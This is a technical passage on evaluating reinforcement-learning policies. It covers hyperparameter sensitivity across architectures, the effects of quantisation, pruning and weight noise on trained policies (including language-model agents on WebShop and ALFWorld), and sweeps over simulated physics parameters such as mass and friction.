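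Jumps of this size are a problem for PPO because it estimates advantages from the old policy's episodes. After a large jump, those estimates no longer describe the states and actions that the new policy will meet. Such jumps can still happen despite PPO's limit on probability changes. The limit removes the gain from pushing an action's probability past it, but all states share the same weights, so an update for one state also shifts the probabilities in others. A larger network's policy probably changes more at the same learning rate because each output adds up the changes in many more weights.

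The results for TRPO, an older relative of PPO that caps the average KL divergence of each update, fit this explanation. Henderson and colleagues tested three implementations of TRPO on Hopper, and switching the policy network from 64–64 to 400–300 changed the return by between −5% and +11%. This evidence is indirect, since TRPO and PPO differ in other ways. A direct test would be to train PPO's large network with a lower learning rate and check whether both the divergence and the return recover.

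#### What the collapse leaves open

The default learning rate and clipping limit had suited a 64–64 policy network, so moving to 400–300 changed both the network and how well the hyperparameters fitted it. The result shows that PPO fails on Hopper with this network and these settings, but PPO might still learn to hop with a 400–300 network under other settings. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the large network may need a different clipping limit or learning rate. Eshwar and colleagues also kept their settings fixed, so PPO's decline with larger networks on Inverted Pendulum in their study may likewise reflect poorly fitted hyperparameters.

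In a sweep with fixed hyperparameters, a good result for a new network is easier to interpret than a poor one. If the new network matches the default network on settings chosen for the default, better settings can only improve its performance.

### Measuring how much a result depends on tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a number for how much an algorithm relies on tuning for each task. They first rescale performance so that tasks become comparable. For each task, they collect the results of many runs and set the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be the rescaled score on task $e$ with hyperparameter setting $h$, averaged over seeds. For a set of tasks $E$, the sensitivity is

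$$\Phi = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{best setting for each task}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\Gamma(e,h)}_{\text{best single setting for all tasks}}$$

Suppose one setting scores 1.0 on the first task and 0.2 on the second, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. Using the best setting for each task gives an average of 0.90. The best single setting for both tasks is the second, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is $0.90 - 0.75 = 0.15$. An algorithm whose best setting is the same on every task has a sensitivity of zero, even if all its scores are poor, so sensitivity needs to appear beside the tuned score.

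Adkins and colleagues used the measure to compare versions of PPO in more than 4.3 million training runs on simulated robots. The versions rescaled the observations, the value targets or the advantages. Some researchers had promoted such normalisation as a way to make tuning easier, but the versions that raised PPO's score after tuning also raised its sensitivity. The others had a negligible effect on performance and only a marginal effect on sensitivity. None of the versions normalised the values inside the network's hidden layers, so the results don't show whether layer normalisation makes an architecture easier to tune.

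The tuned score minus the sensitivity is the best score with a single setting, which shows what a new version offers someone who won't tune it for each task. If the version adds 0.10 to the tuned score and 0.04 to the sensitivity, its score with a single setting rises by 0.06. If it adds 0.15 to the sensitivity instead, that score falls by 0.05, and only users who tune for each task benefit.

#### Using the measure on architectures

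The same calculation works with architectures in place of tasks. For a set of architectures $A$, all trained on one task,

$$\Phi_{\text{arch}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_h \Gamma(a,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\Gamma(a,h)$$

The numbers from the example can stand for two PPO networks at two learning rates:

| Learning rate | 64–64 | 400–300 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
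| Low | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Best for each network | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

At the high learning rate, the small network leads by 0.8. At the low rate, the large network leads by 0.1. When each network uses its best rate, the small network leads by 0.2, so testing only one rate would give either the wrong winner or a margin four times too large. The sensitivity is again 0.15, meaning that retuning for each network improves the average score by 0.15 over the best single rate for both.

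All architectures must be scored on the same scale, because setting each network's own worst and best results to 0 and 1 would erase the difference the sweep is meant to find. Noise is a harder problem. Choosing a setting for each network always does at least as well as one shared choice, so the sensitivity measure can't be negative, and random errors push it upwards. For example, if two networks both truly score 0.5 under each of two settings, but errors of 0.1 make the first network score 0.6 and 0.4 and the second 0.4 and 0.6, the measured sensitivity is 0.1 instead of zero. Adkins and colleagues ran 200 seeds per setting, but few others have enough compute to do that. A remedy that needs less compute is to choose the settings with one group of seeds and score them with another.

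### Fixed settings and retuned settings side by side

Tarasov and Katzschmann report both kinds of comparison for the same changes. Their method, ReBRAC-v2, learns from a stored dataset without acting in the environment. Its actor is a normalising flow, a stack of invertible layers that turns random noise into an action. Because the layers are invertible, the method can calculate how probable any stored action is. Three terms in the training loss pull the actor towards the stored actions. They are based on the likelihood of the stored action and on the squared and absolute distances between it and the actor's action. Two coefficients set the strength of this pull.

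The authors first tried 576 combinations of settings on six robot and puzzle tasks and settled on a recipe, which averaged 63.7 out of 100. They then removed terms from the loss, once with the old coefficients and once after choosing new ones.

| Terms left in the loss | Old coefficients | Retuned coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 63.7 | – |
| Likelihood and absolute distance | 49.1 | 59.7 |
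| Likelihood and squared distance | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| Both distances | 53.9 | 57.7 |
| Likelihood only | 7.4 | 18.7 |

With the old coefficients, removing the squared distance lowered the score by 14.6 points. Retuning recovered 10.6 of them, so most of the apparent damage came from coefficients that no longer fitted. Retuning also moved this version from last to first among the three versions with two terms, although the retuned scores are too close together to rank with confidence. With both distances removed, retuning recovered only about 11 of the 56 points lost. That version still scored about 70% below the full recipe, which is much better evidence that the actor needs at least one of the distances.

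These changes concern the loss. For changes to the network, Tarasov and Katzschmann report only results with the old settings. Cutting the actor from 14 flow layers to 4 lowered the average by 31.9%, and cutting it to 2 lowered it by 51.0%. Averages at 8, 12 and 18 layers stayed within about 4% of the average at 14, even without retuning, which is good evidence that 8 layers are nearly enough for these tasks. The drops at 2 and 4 layers are harder to interpret, because the search for the recipe had considered only actors with 6 to 16 flow layers, so nobody had looked for settings that suit a very shallow one.

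Another substitution shows how large the error can be. Replacing the recipe's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, with the common AdamW lowered the average by 65.2%, even though the search had found competitive runs that used AdamW with other settings. A reader who saw only the drop would wrongly conclude that the method depends on one particular optimiser.

Bian and colleagues varied the actor's width from 64 to 512 in PPO while keeping the critic and every hyperparameter fixed. On a humanoid robot, wider actors learned faster, with the largest gain between 64 and the next two sizes, 128 and 256. The widest actor's final return was no higher than that of narrower ones, and possibly slightly lower. On a cube-stacking task, wider actors succeeded earlier, but all widths ended at similar success rates. Whether a wider actor is better therefore depends on whether one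 measures learning speed or final performance. The humanoid results may have levelled off at 512 because the learning rate was too high for that width, a milder case of what happened to PPO on Hopper. Retuning the learning rate at 512 would test this explanation.

### Choices that work only in combination

Many sweeps start from a default network and change one thing at a time. This takes few training runs, but it misses changes that help only in combination. Bian and colleagues instead tested all four combinations of two choices. The first was whether the actor's network was plain or had layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The second was whether the actor represented an action as a bell curve over continuous values or as separate probabilities for 41 possible values of each motor command. On simulated walking robots, each change alone improved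 on the standard actor, and the two together did best. On cube stacking, only the combination solved the task reliably. The other three versions stayed near zero success for most of training, so testing one change at a time would have made both changes look useless for that task.

Wang and colleagues provide a second example by varying network depth in contrastive reinforcement learning, where the critic learns to tell which future states belong to the same episode as a given state and action. Their humanoid robot spent 12.6 of 1,000 steps near its goal with 4 layers and 649 with 64 layers. The deep networks combined residual connections, layer normalisation and the Swish activation function, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Removing layer normalisation or replacing Swish with ReLU made the deep networks perform much worse, and Wang and colleagues conclude that all three components are needed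 to get the full benefit of depth.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a gain of 100 points appears only when all three components are present. Adding any one of them to a plain network gains nothing, so a tester relying on the first sweep would reject all three. Removing any one from the full network loses all 100 points, so a tester relying on the second sweep would credit each component with the entire gain. The two sweeps, plus the plain and full networks, take eight versions, which cover every possible combination of the three components. A complete test of three yes-or-no choices therefore takes no more versions than the two partial tests. With five choices, the partial tests take 12 versions and the complete test takes 32, so a tester may have to restrict the complete test to the choices that seem most likely to interact.

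Architecture also interacts with hyperparameters. With 4 layers, batch size (the number of stored steps in each update) made little difference to Wang and colleagues' results on the humanoid. With deeper networks, larger batches brought further gains. Someone who tuned batch size only on the 4-layer network would have concluded that it hardly matters. The training algorithm matters at least as much. SAC and TD3 gained nothing from more than 4 layers on these goal-reaching tasks. When the contrastive method learned from stored data, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments.

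A network also affects the data it learns from. To separate this effect from what the network can represent, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. The benefit of depth therefore came partly from what the network could represent and partly from the better experience a deep policy gathers. This design is useful in any architecture sweep, because an ordinary sweep measures only the two effects combined.

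#### Do newer architectures need less retuning?

SimBa, a 2024 design with residual connections and layer normalisation, and its successor SimBa-v2 are among the networks designed to let reinforcement learning benefit from larger models. If such networks train stably over a wide range of sizes and settings, users should need less retuning. The available evidence is encouraging but indirect. Bian and colleagues used a similar network with their software's default hyperparameters, which differed between walking and manipulation tasks. It did well on 20 tasks without being tuned for each one. This shows that one good setting can serve many tasks, but not how much tuning would have improved the results or whether it would have helped a plain network more. Wang and colleagues added SimBa-v2's form of normalisation, which rescales the weights after each update, to their deep networks. The networks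 then learned faster at both 16 and 32 layers, but faster learning at a single setting does not show that they depend less on that setting.

Testing whether the newer network reduces the need to retune would require a sensitivity score for each architecture, measured on the same tasks and with the same settings to choose from. A higher single-setting score and a lower sensitivity for the newer network would show that it does.

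### Planning the runs

A tester should keep the hyperparameters fixed to support the claim that users can change the network without retuning, but should tune each network with the same number of trials to support the claim that one network is better for the task. If tuning every network would take too much compute, the tester can first run them all with the old settings and then retune a selection, which must include the default network. Retuning only the networks that did badly gives them an advantage, because the best of several trials looks better than a single trial even when the settings make no difference.

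The learning rate is the natural setting to retune first, followed by the clipping limit in PPO and the batch size. For policy-gradient methods, recording the KL divergence of each update adds almost no computation and shows whether updates change the policy much more with a new network than with the default one.

The number of runs grows quickly but remains manageable on small tasks. Three actor sizes and three critic sizes make nine versions. Trying five learning rates on each version, with five seeds per rate, takes 225 runs. Scoring each version's chosen rate with ten new seeds takes another 90, or 315 in all. Eshwar and colleagues ran three times as many on one laptop. Tarasov and Katzschmann needed 1,152 runs to choose the coefficients for the four reduced losses in ReBRAC-v2 and 120 more, with new seeds, to score them.

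The report should give the result for every version on every task, because averages can hide large effects. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed the regularisers from the critic, meaning the noise, dropout and weight decay that limit overfitting, the average score over six tasks fell by only 1.6%. The score dropped from 88.0 to 59.0 on one maze, but rose by about 10 points on each of two other tasks. For each result, including those from versions that failed to learn, the report should list the mean, the spread over seeds, the number of seeds, the number of weights, the training time, the hyperparameters and the software version. The software version matters because Wang and colleagues found that the same networks needed a different number of training steps under two versions of the physics simulator, although deeper networks did better in both.

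## Changing the network of a trained policy

A policy often has to run on different hardware from the machine that trained it. If the new processor is small, engineers may round the network's weights, remove some of them or copy the behaviour into a smaller network. None of these changes requires learning the task again. Researchers also add random noise to the weights to measure how much error a policy tolerates.

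### Four ways to alter a network

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, but cheap processors work fastest with small whole numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, use a common scheme called round-to-nearest. It splits the weights into groups of 128 and gives each group $G$ a scale $s$. With $b$ bits, a weight $w$ becomes

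$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max_{v \in G}|v|}{2^{\,b-1}-1}$$

Suppose a simple CartPole policy multiplies the four observed numbers by four weights, adds the results, and pushes right if the sum is positive and left otherwise. If the largest weight is 0.70 in absolute value, 4-bit quantization uses a scale of 0.70/7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.31 is rounded to three steps, or 0.3.

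| | Position | Velocity | Angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 8 bits ($s$ = 0.0055) | 0.039 | 0.121 | 0.700 | 0.309 |
| 4 bits ($s$ = 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 bits ($s$ = 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits barely changes the rule. At 4 bits, the weight on position rounds to zero, so the policy no longer brings the cart back to the centre. At 2 bits, the policy responds only to the angle. The largest weight in each group sets the scale, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole group.

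Fast integer arithmetic also requires rounding the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Their range depends on the state. Static quantisation fixes their scale in advance from sample data, while dynamic quantisation computes it for each input.

All of this describes post-training quantisation, which rounds a finished policy. In quantisation-aware training, the network rounds its weights and activations while it learns, so testing such a policy is a retraining test. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so the training procedure computes gradients as if there were no rounding.

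Pruning sets individual weights to zero (unstructured pruning) or removes whole units (structured pruning). The simplest methods remove the smallest weights. In the CartPole example, pruning half the weights this way would remove those for the cart's position and velocity, so the policy's actions would depend only on the state of the pole. Other methods use sample data to estimate how much each weight or unit matters, and some adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

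To test how well a policy tolerates weight noise, researchers add a random number to every weight, run the noisy copy, and repeat with fresh noise. Some researchers instead multiply each unit's output by a random factor close to 1, which has the same effect as multiplying all the unit's outgoing weights by that factor.

In distillation, a second network (the student) learns to imitate the policy (the teacher). The tester runs the teacher, records the states it visits and the actions it takes, and trains the student to reproduce those actions. The student can have any architecture. This basic form of distillation is an example of behaviour cloning, learning a policy from recorded actions without using rewards.

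Fine rounding, light pruning and weak noise usually keep the policy's outputs close to their old values. Coarse rounding and heavy pruning can turn the policy into a different function, as when the CartPole rule lost its response to position. Distillation gives the weakest assurance that the function is preserved, because the student has learned to match the teacher only in the recorded states. Some changes have no effect, such as removing a ReLU unit that outputs zero in every state.

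### Comparing actions before running episodes

A tester can feed the same stored states to the original and altered networks and compare their actions. For discrete actions, the natural measure is the share of states in which the chosen action changes. For continuous actions, it is the average absolute difference between the two networks' actions. For policies that sample their actions from a probability distribution, the KL divergence measures how much the two networks' action probabilities differ.

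Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, test weight noise this way. They take 512 states visited by a policy that acts at random, make eight noisy copies of the network, and count how often the preferred action changes. Across 13 settings on small control and navigation tasks, this measure ranked training methods much as a test with full episodes did (rank correlation 0.91), so it is a good way to screen many altered networks with little compute.

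The result depends on which states the tester stores. The original rule from the table and its 4-bit version push the same way in about 98% of CartPole's starting states, which are all close to zero. But suppose the cart is 1.5 units right of centre, the pole leans 0.05 radians to the left, and neither is moving. The original sum is 0.060 − 0.035 = 0.025, so the policy pushes right. Without the position weight, the sum is −0.035 and the policy pushes left. A random policy drops the pole too soon to visit many states like this one. The stored states should therefore include whole episodes from the trained policy and some from the altered policy, and the tester should report the largest differences as well as the average.

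### How small errors grow

Comparing two policies on a good set of states can still miss a dangerous change, because each action affects the states that follow. Suppose a machine is a distance $d$ from its target and the policy's action is added to $d$ at every step. The original policy outputs $-0.005d$, so the distance shrinks by 0.5% per step, while an altered policy outputs $+0.005d$, so it grows by 0.5%. If both start at a distance of 0.01, after 1,000 steps the original policy has brought the machine to within 0.00007 of the target, and the altered one has moved it 1.47 away. In the states that the original policy visits, the two policies' actions never differ by more than 0.0001, so a comparison on those states would show almost no difference.

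*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, small errors in a policy's actions can reduce its return by an amount exponential in the length of the episode. The proof uses a specially constructed task with $H$ steps and policies whose action error is at most $\delta$ times the state's distance from zero. The loss of return can grow at least as fast as $H(e^{cH\delta}-1)$, where $c$ is a constant, even though the squared action error on the expert's states is at most of order $H\delta^2$.

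Their experiments show that the problem also occurs in ordinary simulated robots. They trained a policy with SAC on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, then trained a four-layer network to imitate it using 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. The imitation error fell smoothly during training, but the return fluctuated sharply, even from one weight update to the next. They then took an imitating network with a good return, moved its weights in small steps along two directions taken from training gradients, and ran 20 episodes at each point. The return varied erratically between neighbouring points, while the imitation error changed almost linearly.

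The swings persisted even when the student received fresh episodes at every training step, so too little data was not the cause. Changing the architecture or adding regularisation did not remove them either. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped but slowed training. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights during training and use that as the policy. Because of these swings, a low imitation error is not enough to choose a distilled student. The tester has to run episodes with each candidate, and averaging the weights first makes a bad choice less likely.

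The return landscape is the relation between a policy's weights and its return. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues studied such landscapes in continuous control in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023). *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) plots one for a simulated humanoid by changing a single weight of a trained policy and measuring its performance over a 1,000-step task. The paper attributes the difficulty of such landscapes to the long chain of steps that the policy's feedback links. Ending an episode when the robot falls adds sudden jumps, because a tiny change can determine whether it falls.

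Feedback can also correct errors. A policy that pushes the pole slightly too hard observes the result at the next step and can push back. Block and colleagues found milder swings on some other tasks, including a humanoid. The network alone doesn't determine whether feedback corrects errors or compounds them. In the distance example, the original and altered policies respond equally weakly to the state, so even a Lipschitz-bounded network, which limits how sharply actions respond to observations, could represent either one.

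### What rounding and pruning did to trained policies

The first broad study, *QUARL* (Lam, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2019), rounded the weights and activations of policies trained with four algorithms on Atari games and control tasks. Rounding to 8 or 16 bits lowered scores only slightly on average, with mean relative errors of 2% to 5%. CartPole policies from three algorithms kept their perfect score of 500 at 8 bits. But DQN's score on the game Breakout fell from 214 to 78, while PPO's fell only from 400 to 368.

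The abstract's statement that 8-bit policies lose no reward doesn't fit the study's own drone results either. Three navigation policies of increasing size succeeded in 60%, 74% and 86% of attempts at full precision, and in 45%, 60% and 75% at 8 bits. However, rounding to 8 bits cut the largest policy's time per decision on a small computer from 208 milliseconds to 11, because the rounded network fitted into memory. The largest policy at 8 bits was about as successful as the middle one at full precision, and 12 times as fast.

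*The Impact of Quantization and Pruning on Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Lu, Alemi and Rawassizadeh, 2024) compares three 8-bit quantization methods on five algorithms and five simulated robot tasks. The table shows some of the average returns.

| Policy | Original | Dynamic | Static | Trained with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, Hopper | 3,597 | 3,532 | 2,843 | 1,826 |
| TD3, Humanoid | 5,036 | 441 | 287 | 81 |
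| SAC, Hopper | 2,539 | 3,621 | 2,525 | 2,999 |
| SAC, HalfCheetah | 10,460 | 3,104 | 1,805 | 6,164 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 1,543 | 1,509 | 1,482 | 432 |

Dynamic quantisation reduced TD3's return by 2% on Hopper and 91% on Humanoid. Lu and colleagues recommend it because it gave the best rounded policy in 40% of cases, but training with rounding did so in 36%, and the tables do not show how much results varied between runs. Several policies had also barely learned their task before rounding. PPO's return on Hopper, for example, was 8, so rounding could hardly lower it.

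On HumanoidStandup, in which a robot tries to get up, DDPG and TD3 also gave an odd result: each had the same return, to two decimal places, before and after dynamic rounding. Their actions may have been stuck at the motors' limits, where rounding could not change them. If so, the policies may look robust only because their actions did not depend on their observations.

The pruning results vary just as much. Lu and colleagues removed 5% to 70% of each network and looked for the largest cut that kept 90% of the return. On HumanoidStandup, several policies could lose 70%. By their count, about 40% of all the policies could lose no more than 5%. The paper's tables are inconsistent for SAC on Ant, a four-legged robot. One lists a return of 282 after 5% pruning, down from 3,500, while another gives 25% as a suitable amount to prune.

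#### Two or three bits can be enough

In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) obtained much better results by training with rounding from the start. They trained SAC policies on five simulated robots, with ten seeds per configuration. Policies with 2- or 3-bit weights and internal activations matched 32-bit policies. Hopper needed 16 units per layer, 2-bit weights and 6-bit inputs, while HalfCheetah needed 256 units, 3-bit weights and 8-bit inputs.

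The test for a match was lenient. A low-bit policy passed if its average return was within one standard deviation of the 32-bit policy's average. On Hopper, the 32-bit average was about 2,700 with a standard deviation of about 700, so a low-bit policy could lose a quarter of that return and still pass.

The inputs needed more precision than the rest of the network. Kresse and Lampert suggest that coarse inputs make similar sensor readings indistinguishable, and that later layers can't recover the lost detail. Sharing one scale across inputs with different ranges makes this worse. If the largest reading is 100, an 8-bit step is about 0.8, so an angle of 0.3 rounds to zero. Kresse and Lampert normalised each input separately, which improved the rounded DDPG policies. A shared input scale might explain some of the collapses that Lu and colleagues saw at 8 bits, although neither study tested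 this. The two studies also got very different results from SAC on HalfCheetah with rounding during training, so "8-bit" alone doesn't describe a perturbation precisely enough. A report should say which numbers were rounded and how each scale was set.

Policies trained at full precision seem to need more bits. Kresse and Lampert cite an earlier experiment on a real inverted pendulum, in which a trained policy largely kept its return with 4-bit weights but lost much of it with 3-bit weights. They also cite reports of reinforcement-learning networks that work with over 95% of their weights set to zero. These sparsity results concern individual weights, and several come from networks that were sparse during training, so they don't contradict the low tolerance that Lu and colleagues found when pruning finished policies. Zeros scattered through a network bring little benefit in hardware, so Kresse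 and Lampert reduced the number of units instead.

Rounding may leave a policy's return unchanged in the nominal environment but lower it under other conditions, such as when the policy's commands arrive late.

### Language-model agents

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the same kinds of change on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning to act by writing short text commands. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated online shop and buys a product that fits a description, within 15 steps. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks in a text-based world, within 50 steps. The table gives success rates for frozen policies, averaged over three training seeds. The noise multiplies the output of each unit in the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a language model's weights. The pruning removes units or individual weights from these layers.

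| Change | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 56.7% | 88.4% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 45.2% | 87.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.6% | 47.8% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.10 | 45.9% | 84.8% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.20 | 18.7% | 65.0% |
| 30% of individual weights removed | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| 20% of units removed | 2.3% | 41.7% |

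Rounding to 8 bits did no measurable harm, but at 4 bits the WebShop agent's success rate fell by more than four fifths. Testing only at 8 bits would not have revealed this drop. The 6-bit WebShop result varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

The recorded episodes show how the agents failed. One agent with 6-bit weights found a suitable blouse and chose the right colour and size, but then kept clicking on the size, 12 times in all, until it ran out of steps without buying anything. The page stayed the same after each click, so the agent faced nearly the same decision each time and repeated its mistake. Another agent, under noise, chose a sensible command but left out the tags that must surround it, so the environment ignored the command.

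Long episodes cannot fully explain this fragility. ALFWorld allows more than three times as many steps as WebShop, yet its agents withstood every change in the table better. The paper contrasts its results with published findings that language models tolerate rounding and pruning well when they only answer questions. It does not test the same model on such questions, so it doesn't establish how much of the fragility comes from acting over many steps.

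Wang, Li and colleagues also trained agents with noise in the network, adding less to the units that performance was most sensitive to. On WebShop, these agents succeeded in 60.0% of tasks with the network unchanged and 55.7% with 6-bit weights, compared with 45.2% for ordinary agents. With 4-bit weights, they succeeded in only 8.2%, no better than the others.

### Neighbourhood width

Results at one noise level are hard to compare, because that level may harm no policy or destroy them all. Nisioti and colleagues instead look for the noise level at which a policy starts to fail. They define a policy's neighbourhood as the region around its weights in which it still solves its task, and the neighbourhood's width as the noise radius at which half of 64 perturbed copies fail.

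To make a copy, they draw random noise $\xi_\ell$ for each weight matrix or bias vector $\theta_\ell$ and rescale it:

$$\tilde\theta_\ell = \theta_\ell + \epsilon\,\|\theta_\ell\|\,\frac{\xi_\ell}{\|\xi_\ell\|}$$

The bars denote length, the square root of the sum of squares, so a radius $\epsilon$ of 0.1 means noise one tenth as long as the weights themselves. A copy solves the task if its return is at least halfway from an untrained network's return to the best method's. The test uses eight radii from 0.001 to 3, and interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives the width. If 20 of the 64 copies fail at 0.03 and 44 fail at 0.1, the width is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.1} \approx 0.055$.

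The original policy must already solve the task. If it has learned nothing, every altered copy will perform just as badly, and a careless calculation would give a very wide neighbourhood.

Nisioti and colleagues compared PPO with evolution strategies, a method that runs many noisy copies of a network and moves its weights towards the copies that did best. The median width for evolution strategies was 3.9 times PPO's across 13 settings, and 34 times PPO's on CartPole. It makes sense that a method that scores noisy copies during training would find weights that tolerate noise. However, every policy had trained through a series of changing tasks, so the ratios may not hold for PPO policies trained on a single task. The comparison also left out 27% of PPO's saved policies because they did not solve their current task.

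#### Scaling the noise

Adding noise of the same size to every weight disrupts a large network more than a small one. In a CartPole policy, each second-layer unit sums 8 inputs if the hidden layers have 8 units, and 256 if they have 256. If the inputs are all about 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the sums shift by about 0.03 in the small network and 0.16 in the large one. Wide networks also tend to have smaller weights, so the same noise is larger in proportion. Scaling the noise so that its norm is a fixed fraction of each weight matrix's norm largely removes both effects.

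ReLU networks provide another reason to scale the noise to each weight matrix. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the policy's actions exactly the same. If every unit in a layer is rescaled like this, noise of a fixed size does far more harm through the outgoing weights than before, but noise proportional to each matrix affects the original and rescaled networks alike.

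Tanh networks lack this symmetry, so Nisioti and colleagues gave every weight in them noise of the same size. This choice can determine which training method appears more robust. On a set of physics puzzles called Kinetix, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 made about 6% of copies fail a puzzle the original policy had solved for evolution strategies, and 7% for PPO. The two methods therefore tolerated the same absolute noise about equally well. The typical weight was 3.1 for evolution strategies and 0.12 for PPO, so PPO's network withstood about 26 times as much noise relative to its weights. A report should therefore give both the absolute size of the noise and its size relative to the weights.

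The direction of the noise could matter too. Training moves weights along gradients rather than at random, so a policy might tolerate larger changes along its training path. Nisioti and colleagues, who cite Rahn and colleagues for this possibility, tested it by moving each policy along the step that training took on the next task, scaled from a tenth of its length to eight times its length. PPO policies failed at the same distance as in random directions (median ratio 1.00). Policies trained with a PPO variant that regularly resets inactive units failed at about twice the distance they did in random directions. Rounding and pruning also change the weights in particular directions, which this test did not cover, so showing that a policy tolerates large random changes does not replace testing the actual rounded or pruned network.

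## Changing the physics of the environment

A deployed policy rarely runs under exactly the same physics it was trained with. Loads get heavier, floors get slippery and motors wear out. A dynamics sweep measures how such differences affect a frozen policy. The tester changes the simulator's physical parameters, runs the policy at each setting and records where its performance falls.

### Choosing parameters and ranges

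On CartPole, a tester can vary gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the push force. For a walking robot, testers usually vary body mass, friction, joint damping and motor strength. The choice should depend on what could differ on the real machine, not on what is easy to change in the simulator. Gravity can be changed with one line of code, but it is nearly constant on Earth. Doubling gravity is also a poor substitute for adding a heavy load, because it doubles the weight of every part without making any part harder to accelerate.

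The range for each physical parameter should come from measurements where these exist. A tester can weigh the robot with its lightest and heaviest loads, or measure the force of a new motor and a worn one. The sweep should cover the measured range and then continue until the policy fails, which shows how much margin the policy has.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulation to push a puck across a table with a robot arm. The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, and they varied the simulated one from 0.1 to 0.4 kg. They varied the masses of the arm's parts from a quarter to four times the default. They drew these masses on a logarithmic scale, which makes parts heavier and lighter than the default equally common. Drawing uniformly from the same range would make a part heavier 80% of the time.

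### Keeping the changed system physically possible

A heavier body is also harder to turn. Doubling a body's density without changing its dimensions doubles both its mass and its moment of inertia (its resistance to turning). Doubling all its lengths at the same density multiplies its mass by 8 and its inertia by 32. Robot simulators often store mass and inertia separately, so a script that scales only the mass produces a body with the wrong inertia. Changing the density avoids this mistake if the simulator calculates both mass and inertia from it.

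CartPole has a similar trap. The Farama Foundation's code calculates the total mass, and the product of the pole's mass and length, once when it creates the environment. A tester who later changes only the pole's mass leaves both at their old values. The consequences follow from the equation of motion. For a pole that is nearly upright and not yet moving, the angular acceleration is

$$\ddot\theta \approx \frac{g\,\theta - F/M}{\ell\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m}{M}\right)}$$

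where $\theta$ is the lean, $g$ is gravity (9.8), $F$ is the push (10), $m$ is the pole's mass (0.1), $M$ is the total mass (1.1) and $\ell$ is half the pole's length (0.5). The gravity term tips the pole over and the push term rights it. The table shows how much each changes when the tester updates everything correctly.

| Change | Tipping effect of gravity | Righting effect of a push |
|---|---|---|
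| Pole mass doubled | +6% | −2% |
| Pole mass five times as large | +24% | −9% |
| Cart mass doubled | −3% | −49% |
| Push force halved | none | −50% |
| Pole length halved | +100% | +100% |

If the total mass were not updated, doubling the pole's mass would make a push 8% stronger instead of 2% weaker. The table also shows that doubling the pole's mass is a mild test. Eshwar and colleagues used this change as one of their six variants, and it unsurprisingly made little difference. A calculation like this takes minutes and can show that a planned change is too weak to be worth testing.

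The tester should also check that the task is still solvable. A push of force $F$ can right a motionless pole leaning at angle $\theta$ only if $\tan\theta$ is less than $F/(Mg)$, where $M$ is the combined mass of the cart and pole. At the 12-degree limit, that requires a force of at least 2.3, so a test at a force of 1 would include leaning poles that no policy could keep from falling. A complicated robot seldom has such a formula, and the best check is whether the retrained reference policy succeeds.

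### How long each change lasts

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify disturbances by how often they change. Noise in sensors, motors or the surroundings takes a new value at every step, the starting state is drawn once per episode, and parameters such as a robot's mass stay fixed while the agent remains in one environment.

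In a dynamics sweep, a parameter can keep one value for a whole batch of episodes, take a new value at the start of each episode, or change during an episode. For a frozen policy that carries no memory between episodes, the first two measure the same thing. Running a batch at each value gives a curve of performance against the parameter, and drawing a new value for each episode gives the average of that curve over the range. Changing the parameter during an episode also tests how the policy handles the switch, which may come in the middle of a stride.

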